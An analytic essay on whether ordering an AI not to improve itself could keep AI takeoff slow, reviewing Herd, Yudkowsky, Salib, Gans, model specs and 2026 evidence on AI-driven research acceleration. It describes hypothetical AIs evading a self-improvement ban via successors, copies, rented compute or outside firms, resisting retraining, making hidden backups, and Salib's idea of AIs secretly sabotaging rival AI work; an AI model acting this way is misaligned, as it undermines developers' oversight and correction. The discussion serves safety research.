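This reply seems strong for faults that people can think of planting. It is weaker for Gillen's hidden faults, because a helper could find every planted fault and still miss one that nobody had imagined, including one of its own. People would then have to keep doing some of the checking themselves, so correction would still take days of human work. Carlsmith does not expect AI help to remove the need for restraint. He thinks that even if the AIs doing the research cannot solve the problem, they could produce evidence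 of how dangerous it is, which would give people a better reason to slow down.

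## Ordering an AI not to improve itself

Carlsmith wants people to hold back AI development while safety work catches up. An obedient AI seems to make this easy, because its principal can order it not to improve itself. If recursive self-improvement would be the cause of a fast takeoff, an AI that obeys this order keeps takeoff slow, and people have time to ask questions and make repairs. Correction by instruction would then not depend on progress happening to be slow, because people could keep it slow with an instruction.

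The proposal suits instruction-following AI better than value-aligned AI. A value-aligned AI might conclude that its values require it to become ten times as capable, because it could then cure more diseases. An instruction-following AI would leave that decision to its principal.

The argument for ordering an AI not to improve itself is circular. People want time because the AI's obedience may be faulty, but they would rely on that same obedience to get the time. Herd claims in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that people can turn partial alignment into full alignment if the AI gets smarter slowly enough. If people rely on an order to slow the AI down, the partial alignment also has to keep its progress slow from the first day, before anyone has repaired any faults.

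The order could still help, because an AI can be faulty in one respect and sound in another. An AI that misunderstands an order about a hospital's electricity bill might still obey a plain order to leave its own code alone. As before, let p be the chance that the AI's obedience works without any repair. Let r be the chance that an AI with some other fault in its obedience still obeys the order not to improve itself. If people correct a failure in time with probability a in a slow takeoff and b in a fast one, things turn out well with probability

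p + (1 − p)(ra + (1 − r)b).

With made-up values of 50% for p, 60% for a and zero for b, the result is 80% if a faulty AI always obeys this order, 65% if it obeys half the time, and 50% if it never obeys, in which case the order achieves nothing. The calculation favors the proposal because it assumes that only the AI's own disobedience could make takeoff fast.

The value of r depends on what is wrong with the AI. If it has only misunderstood a few tasks, r may be close to 100%. If it rejects its principal's authority and is hiding this, it has more reason to disobey this order than most others, because becoming more capable would help it evade the rest.

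### What the order would have to cover

The order "Do not improve yourself" leaves unclear which actions it rules out. The table applies three more precise wordings to seven things an AI might do.

| Action | "Do not change your own weights" | "Do not increase your own abilities" | "Do nothing that makes any AI more capable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining itself | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Keeping notes on which methods worked | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
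| Writing itself a new tool | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Renting more computing power | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Starting a thousand copies of itself | Allows | Unclear | Forbids |
| Building a more capable successor | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| Writing training code for human researchers | Allows | Allows | Forbids |

In its narrowest wording, the order forbids an AI only from changing its own weights. This has almost no effect, because developers already freeze a model's weights when they release it, and a deployed model does not normally change them. The order still allows the AI to improve itself in every other way.

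Notes and tools can make a model with frozen weights much more capable. Memory can also affect whether the model obeys. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, a 2025 follow-up essay, Herd points out that a system that reasons about how to interpret its goals and remembers its conclusions is in effect changing its own alignment. For example, an AI ordered not to improve itself might decide that "improve" refers only to retraining, write this down, and act on the note from then on.

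More computing power lets the same model work on more problems at once or think longer about each. It is harder to say whether the middle wording covers copies, because no single copy is more capable than the original. The answer depends on whether "your own abilities" means the abilities of one copy or of the whole group. As a group, a thousand copies could do a year of one copy's research in about nine hours if the work could be split evenly.

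The middle wording has a much larger gap in the row on successors. A new model is not the old model, so an AI could build one without increasing its own abilities. An order that allows this does not prevent recursive self-improvement, the main cause of a fast takeoff.

Training code is even harder to deal with, because a human researcher asks for it, runs it and owns the result. The AI may not know what the code is for, since a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers could be used to forecast the weather or to train the next model.

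Only the broadest wording rules out all these routes, and it forbids much of the work that AI companies give their models every day, such as finding errors in training software, preparing data and running experiments. It would also forbid many corrections. For example, an AI could not help retrain a coding agent to repair its code instead of deleting the failed tests, because this makes the agent a more capable programmer as well as better behaved. It is doubtful that the ban would allow the experiments in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared alignment training data for a more advanced model. A ban this broad would slow the capability loop, but it would also take AI help away from the safety loop.

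A company could compromise by permitting small improvements and forbidding large ones, but small improvements add up. An AI that made itself 1% more capable every day would double its capability in 70 days without breaking a rule against larger steps. The company could instead require a person to approve each improvement, but reviewers could fall behind, as they can with monitoring flags.

Asking the principal about doubtful cases would not always settle them, because the principal may not have a clear wish. The company giving the order wants AI progress to stay slow enough for corrections, but it also wants its AI to help with this week's training run. No interpretation of the order can satisfy both wishes if the training run is what makes progress fast.

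### Why a capable AI might work around the order

Yudkowsky raised a different difficulty in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* (2016), a short article for an online reference work on alignment. He thinks people probably do not want the first AGIs to improve themselves as quickly as possible. But self-improvement is useful for almost any goal, from curing a disease to winning at chess, so agents with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue it. Researchers call such a step a convergent instrumental strategy.

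A developer who adds a ban on self-improvement to an AI with some other goal creates a conflict inside the AI. An AI whose goal is to design the best possible battery, but which is ordered not to improve itself, would design better batteries if it were better at chemistry. The search that finds unusual battery designs can also find unusual ways to get better at chemistry, such as paying an outside firm to build "battery research software" that is in fact a more capable AI. The AI can find such a plan just by looking for the most effective one that the ban fails to rule out, even if it doesn't resent the ban.

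Yudkowsky objects to making such a ban the only line of defence, because the AI then wants to defeat it. He thinks this violates the principle that developers should not build an AI whose intelligence works against their precautions. He would instead remove the incentive, so that the AI does not look for ways to improve itself. The article presents this as a problem for researchers to solve and offers no method.

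The objection does not apply to an AI whose main goal is to follow instructions, because the ban is then part of that goal. But in his later essay, Herd says current models have roughly four training objectives: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. An AI with a strong drive to solve hard problems has a reason to become more capable that does not come from its principal, much as the battery designer does. Herd expects instruction-following to become the most important of these objectives, but not the only one.

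Yudkowsky has also described an AI designed from the start not to improve itself, which he calls a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI. Developers would build it from algorithms they understand and make it powerful by running them on a very large number of computers. They would watch its processes continuously and not let it redesign itself. Because the design would stay the same, methods for reading the AI's thoughts would keep working, and developers would not have to ensure that its goals survived a long series of redesigns.

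Yudkowsky did not think good intentions were enough to produce an AI that does not improve itself. People cannot rewire their own brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic better than their brains allowed. An AI that could not alter its own code might likewise build things outside itself that thought the way it would prefer to think. Its developers would need to supervise it constantly to notice this, and might still miss some cases. They would also give up whatever capabilities self-improvement could have brought, and Yudkowsky did not know whether an AI with this handicap could stay ahead of less careful projects.

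Today's language models fit the description only partly. Their developers understand the training algorithm but cannot read most of what a network has learned. The boundary between an AI redesigning itself and ordinary AI research is also blurry. Programmers have used software to develop better software for decades, and each generation of tools has taken over more of the work. Human involvement could shrink gradually until it makes no difference, without any particular day on which self-improvement began.

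Yudkowsky still draws a line because AI might become good at designing AI long before it could help people control it. His example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved itself somewhat but left every problem of control to Lenat. The agents that repaired alignment failures for Chen and colleagues have helped more with control than Eurisko did, at least where people had already defined the failure and built a test for it.

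### When a later instruction conflicts with the order

An order telling an AI not to improve itself has to last for months or years, while most instructions concern the task at hand. Herd notes that developers currently train models to carry out the most recent instruction, which would give a sufficiently capable AI reason to resist the next one.

The ban on self-improvement could fail in two ways if the AI cares only about its latest instruction. Suppose it receives the ban on Monday and a new task on Tuesday. It may treat the ban as out of date, or it may make itself more capable so that it can finish the task before anyone can interrupt. In both cases it is following Tuesday's instruction instead of the more important ban.

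Herd's proposed fix is a ranked list of standing orders that accompanies every task. The AI's first priority is to shut down if its principal tells it to, its second is to stay open to future instructions, and its third is the latest task. Shutdown has to come first because an AI that cared most about receiving future instructions would have a reason to stay switched on. Herd says the list feels uncomfortably like a "clumsy hack", but points out that current models can already rank several goals fairly well, so developers might try it.

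The list does not mention self-improvement, and it is not obvious where a ban on it should go. The natural place is between staying open to instructions and the latest task. The ban must rank above the latest task, or any difficult task could override it. But if it ranked above staying open to instructions, the AI might refuse to be retrained because retraining would improve it.

Ranking openness to instructions strictly above the ban on self-improvement can have an unwanted effect. Suppose a hidden backup copy would raise the chance of the AI receiving its principal's next instruction from 99.9% to 99.99%. An AI that tried to maximise its openness would make the copy, however slight the gain, because openness ranks above the ban. Developers would do better to tell the AI not to obstruct future instructions, which it can do by leaving things as they are. It would then have no reason to seek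 more computing power or more copies to stay available.

The AI also has to know whose instructions can lift the ban, because if its principal can lift it with a sentence, an impostor may be able to as well. Herd asks how the AI would recognise its principal, what it would do if the principal died, and how it would settle a conflict between members of a group. He worries most about jailbreaks. At the time of his essay, people with the right skills could get language models to follow essentially any instruction, and he saw no clear trend towards models resisting this better. He suggests limiting who has access to very powerful systems and using a second system to watch for suspicious requests, but expects neither to be perfect.

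### Whether an AI would want a more capable successor

All of this assumes that the AI would improve itself unless something stopped it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes that in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that created it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. If he is right, the order might ask an AI only to refrain from something it already had good reason to avoid. (Salib says that readers can take words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

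His main example is an AI that its makers trained to produce paper clips. It earned its rewards in training by bending metal, and came to value bending metal for its own sake. It then considers training a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster, earn its rewards that way, and come to value casting. It would then be an improvement by the standard of the original reward but a disaster for the first AI, because a stronger rival would take the world's metal and melt it.

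Researchers have observed this sort of error, which they call goal misgeneralisation, in simple systems. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI that copied its own reward into a successor could not be sure what the successor would learn from that reward, and Salib thinks the AI would be no better than people at working out its own goals from billions of numbers.

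According to Salib, what an AI does depends on whether it can improve itself, see the risk in doing so, and align an improved AI with its own goals. The order in which it gains these abilities matters because each gap between them either holds the AI back or leaves it free to continue. The table gives the six possible orders, with Salib's initial estimate of the danger to people under each.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does | Danger |
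|---|---|---|
| Improve itself, see the risk, align successors | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve itself, align successors, see the risk | Improves itself to the limit without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve itself, align successors | Holds back until it can align successors | Low |
| See the risk, align successors, improve itself | Holds back until it has both other abilities | Low |
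| Align successors, see the risk, improve itself | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High |
| Align successors, improve itself, see the risk | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely see the risk of improving itself first, then become able to do it, and learn to align its successors last. Almost anyone can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, but few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, could explain the risk but did not seem very good at AI research. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if the AIs can choose, while people and AIs both work on alignment.

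He also argues that the dangerous orders are less alarming than they look. In several of them, AI learns to align its successors before it can improve itself. That would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI, and since people can already improve AI, they should be close to solving alignment too. This reassurance depends on alignment being as hard for AIs as it is for people, and it would be weaker if AIs doing research turned out to be unusually good at preserving an AI's goals.

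AI research by AI has advanced greatly since 2024, and capabilities have not levelled off, so takeoff can proceed without any AI wanting it to. This does not refute Salib, because people decide what today's systems work on. He allows that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves, and his argument excludes systems that people use as research tools and that have no awareness of their own goals.

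The AI Salib describes avoids improving itself because a changed AI might not share its goals. The motive that would make it obey an order not to improve itself would also make it resist retraining, which is often meant to change an AI's goals. Soares and colleagues described this problem in 2015. Salib even suggests that such AIs might secretly stop people from building better ones by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He presents this as a possible benefit to humanity, but for anyone who relies on instructions to correct an AI, it would be sabotage by an AI that had stopped obeying them.

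### An economist's version

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In his model, anyone with more power can take everything from anyone with less. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources that a person of strength s holds. An AI that wants to make paper clips starts with no power and can buy strength y at a cost of c(y). If it does so, it ends up with

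∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y),

the resources of everyone weaker than itself minus what it spent on becoming strong. If each step in strength always brings in more than it costs, the AI does best to become stronger than everybody. For example, if f(s) is always 10 and c(y) is 4y, the AI gains 6y, which is largest when y is 1. It then takes all 10 units that people own and has 6 left for paper clips.

Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires one that specialises in accumulating power. The paper-clip AI, which has no power of its own, now has the same problem that people had with it. If it switches on the power-seeking AI, that AI will take all its resources and the paper-clip AI will make no paper clips. It therefore leaves the other AI off so that it can make some, and people keep their property.

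Gans thinks it would probably not work for the paper-clip AI to give the power-seeking AI it creates the goal of handing over what it gathers. The power-seeking AI would have to switch itself off when the job was done, but it could never be quite certain that it was no longer needed. As long as it saw some chance of needing more power, it would keep gathering resources that the paper-clip AI wanted for paper clips.

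The model still permits a takeoff in research. The paper-clip AI switches on AIs that specialise in research, because they gather no power themselves and it can withhold resources from them. Research could therefore speed up without limit while every AI avoided power. In practice, research and power may be hard to separate, since a new method of breaking into computers is both a research result and a source of power.

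The result also fails, and the AI goes back to taking everything, if the AI can improve itself directly and commit its later self to its original goals. Gans calls this an integrated AI. He says his paper cannot settle whether one is possible and recommends that AI researchers study the question. Salib calls Gans's paper excellent but considers its assumptions about specialised helpers and about the AI being unable to solve alignment highly debatable. Salib's own argument covers an AI that retrains itself, but it relies on claims about what is difficult, whereas Gans has a proof.

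*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) derives a similar brake for another type of agent, which acts to make what it perceives both predictable and close to what it prefers. Such an agent incurs a penalty for changing how it perceives the world, because it cannot easily predict what it would then see. The minimum penalty rises at least with the square of the change, so it at least quadruples when the change doubles. The brake is weakest on changes to the agent's beliefs about how the world works, and it loosens in a crisis. The tests used models with at most 1,738 parameters, and results for this type of agent may not hold for language models.

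The relaxation in a crisis could also matter for other AIs. As Salib notes, people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. If an AI expected its developers to replace it next month with a model that did not share its goals, it might prefer a risky successor of its own.

### An AI that can align its successors

Any protection people get from an AI's fear of its successors ends when the AI learns to align them with itself. An AI that wants to bend metal could then build a vastly more capable AI that also wants to bend metal, and people would be no safer than if the first AI had never been afraid. Salib's pause is useful only if people solve alignment first and correct the existing AIs before the pause ends. He accepts that if people build superhuman AIs directly, those AIs would probably solve alignment before people do.

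Fear of successors might also slow down well-meaning AIs the most, because simple goals could be easier to pass on intact than complicated ones. An AI that cared about human welfare in all its detail might hesitate for years over whether a successor would share its concern, while one that wanted only paper clips could satisfy itself quickly and go ahead. But nobody has shown that simple goals are easier to preserve in neural networks, and Salib's metal-bending example suggests that even simple goals can shift.

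An AI could also become much more capable without fully solving alignment. It could run exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals, or move to faster chips. Salib replies that if an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, its copies would be competitors, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. He also thinks the AI might have to build a chip factory to get better hardware, which people would probably notice. These doubts are reasonable for a large expansion, but weaker for an AI that rents existing chips for a week and deletes its copies when they have finished.

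An instruction-following AI with the same skill could instead align a successor with its principal's instructions. That would be the best outcome the proposal could produce. But if the first AI's obedience were flawed, the successor would inherit the flaw and be better able to hide it.

### What developers tell their models

Developers already give their models written rules that overlap with the order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, barred them from adopting aims of their own, such as preserving themselves, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power, data and credentials. This rule covers much of the table above, but only where the AI acts for its own ends. It does not cover a model that rents more chips because its user asked for a faster result.

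OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a new section requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make their actions easy to follow, and to report any sign that they are misaligned or that someone has compromised the oversight. He considers the document similar to its predecessor overall, with the red lines unchanged.

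The new version also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, which closes one of the gaps in the sample order. A model forbidden to increase its own abilities could not ask another model to do it, or pay a firm for "battery research software". The new version rules out building a successor only if someone has prohibited that too.

Another change is in the opposite direction. The duty to control and communicate side effects used to be a root-level rule, which users and outside developers cannot override, but it is now a user-level rule, which users can override. A typical side effect is gaining extra computing power or access rights during a task. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he passes on an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference to what users could already do.

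Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority, with which all other guidance should agree. This gives it a stronger role in training than a list of orders would have. It is written for general-access models, and some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit it, so a rule in the constitution may not fully apply to every model that might work on a successor.

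Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals in its constitution. OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) on the German news site KIberblick. For most rules, a company can discover after release that a model breaks them and then retrain it, but a model that breaks a rule against self-improvement could improve itself too quickly for the company to do this.

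### Who can lift the order

Even if an AI perfectly obeys an order not to improve itself, its principal can withdraw the order. A company that wants a better model can tell the AI to build one, and an instruction-following AI will help. Under OpenAI's new Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, a model that thinks people are making a mistake should warn them and then let them decide, even when the instructions come from OpenAI. This is desirable in an AI that people can correct, but it also means the model will not hold its developers back for long if they have heard the warning and still want to go faster.

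Ordering an AI not to improve itself may not slow its progress, even if the company never withdraws the order. Researchers can still ask the AI for better training code one day, cleaner data the next and a new experiment the day after. The AI never acts on its own initiative, and each request comes from a person with the authority to make it. If the researchers approve requests as fast as the AI can fulfil them, capability can double as often as if the AI were improving itself.

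An order not to self-improve can stop an AI from starting a fast takeoff that nobody asked for, but it does not restrain people who want one. An AI of the kind Salib describes might resist developers who tried to start one, because it would fear the model they were building. An obedient AI would not resist, so any limit on the pace has to bind the people who give the instructions, for example through a company policy or a law that makes them wait before using a new model to help build the next.

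## How fast AI capabilities are rising

How soon developers will need such a limit depends on how quickly AI is improving and whether that improvement is accelerating. Christiano and Yudkowsky had few measurements of either when they argued about takeoff in 2021. Evidence from 2026 suggests a slow takeoff that is speeding up. Capability doubles every few months, and at one leading company AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration.

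### What a time horizon measures

To measure time horizons, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and times them. AI agents then make six attempts at each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task of length t is

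1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a ten-hour horizon would usually need less than ten hours for a ten-hour task. It is also unreliable at tasks of that length. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability but only one hour at 80%. If its results follow the curve above, it would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about 13 minutes.

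METR added longer tasks because its older ones could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. If the trend continues, the best public models will have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

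METR measures those hours by timing people who come to each task without background, like a new hire. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Agents do worse on messier work, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks of that kind from METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check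 the answer, so developers can train on it directly. There is no such check for whether a repaired model is safe to release, so the human part of a correction may be speeding up much less than you would expect from the 3.6-month figure.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks are, and horizons would be growing faster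 than they appear to be.

A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the fast growth of a few years ago look less impressive, but not the recent growth, which has taken place well above 30 minutes.

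### What Anthropic reported in June

Faster growth in AI capabilities matters more for correction if AI is causing it, because each advance could then speed up the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gave the first detailed figures from inside a leading company. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

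Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the training code for a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

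Anthropic considers judgement the main thing Claude still lacks. To test it, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did better than the human researcher 64% of the time. Because of how the moments were chosen, the result shows that newer models are better than older ones at avoiding such mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they have better judgement than researchers in general.

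Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because AI's judgement does not improve with more computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since nothing it can measure has slowed down yet. In the second, AI does most of the work of building AI while people set the direction and judge the results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, Claude designs and trains its own successors. Anthropic worries more about the second and third, which would leave much less time to prepare.

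### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Writing code is only part of research, and research is only part of what makes AI more capable. The table uses simple assumptions at each step to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold increase raises AI capability.

| Quantity | Increase | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic's figure |
| Research output per person | 2.8 times | Coding was half of the work, and the other half has not sped up |
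| Speed of improvement in algorithms | 1.7 times | Computing power for experiments matters as much as research labour, and has grown no faster than before |
| Speed of capability growth | 1.3 times | Better algorithms used to provide half of the growth, and larger training runs the other half |

The second and third figures are each the square root of the one before, because what sped up in each case is one of two equally important inputs. The last figure is the average of 1.7 and 1. AI help with work other than coding would raise all three.

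The table is also based on the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job, and people ask for extra tools and tests that they would not have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Staff estimates of how much faster they work with AI can also be unreliable. In a March poll, the median member of Anthropic's research teams reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and thought it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) warned that a later version of the experiment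 had probably underestimated the benefit of AI, because it was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

In spring 2026 Todd cited an estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. He thought this would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.2. He suspected that Mythos Preview, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two months, was a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run.

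### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November there was better evidence that the acceleration was real. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

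METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It tentatively guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, which counts against one of Todd's explanations.

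The estimate has two weaknesses. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the main estimate to 1.4. That figure may be lower because earlier measurements understated the capabilities of Anthropic's older models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

The other weakness is that outsiders cannot check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

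The acceleration surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The surprise is partly because outsiders see only the released models. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, whereas from the released models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

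Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through the table above, from the pace of capability growth to the research labour it requires. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If larger training runs contribute as much as before, doubling the pace of capability growth requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, so she squares that figure, which gives a four- to ninefold increase in research labour. Keeping up the new pace takes still more labour because researchers find the easy improvements first, and she suggests that AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Staff there report a speedup of about twelvefold. The similarity is suggestive, but staff reports of this kind have been unreliable before.

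Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

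On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to OpenAI's figures, agents are taking over much of the company's research work but are not yet directing it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June they had worked less than the people did. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

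OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, twice the share in March. Success varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed in 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

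That unevenness limits how much a company can gain, just as the part of a correction that humans do limits how much AI can shorten it. OpenAI explains in its September report that as automation spreads, the tasks agents cannot do take up more of researchers' time and slow everything else. It therefore expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

The main evidence against an acceleration in AI progress comes from Google DeepMind. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 Decrypt article, reported that the lab found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of capability rose steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing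 power and investment.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true, because if improvements are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady. But the measurement showed no acceleration, and it is stronger evidence than an interview remark. Together with the figure of 1.4 for all developers, it suggests that the industry as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has.

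### The software feedback loop

Doubling the pace of AI progress would still be far slower than a takeoff that lasts days. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict a much larger speedup, with many years of progress happening in months once AI agents can do the research. The usual mechanism is a software feedback loop. AI agents find better algorithms, which make the agents more productive, so they find the next improvements sooner. The loop needs no new chips, so the time it takes to build factories doesn't slow it down.

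Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Capability here means how much research AI can do on a fixed number of chips.

If r is exactly 1, each doubling of capability takes twice as much new effort as the one before. But AI also does research twice as fast by then, so each doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the effort required less than doubles, and each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If r is below 1, the effort required more than doubles, and the doublings get longer. In this simple model, each one takes

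2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as its predecessor. The table shows what happens if AI does all the research and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | Same length | 6 months | 5 years |
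| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2 days | 15 months |

A value of r above 1 can therefore still leave time for corrections. At 1.2, even the tenth doubling leaves time for a correction that takes a few weeks. At 2, the first doublings leave plenty of time but the last leave almost none, so developers could make several successful corrections before one came too late. The loop cannot run forever at any value of r, because algorithms must eventually approach the limit of what the chips can do.

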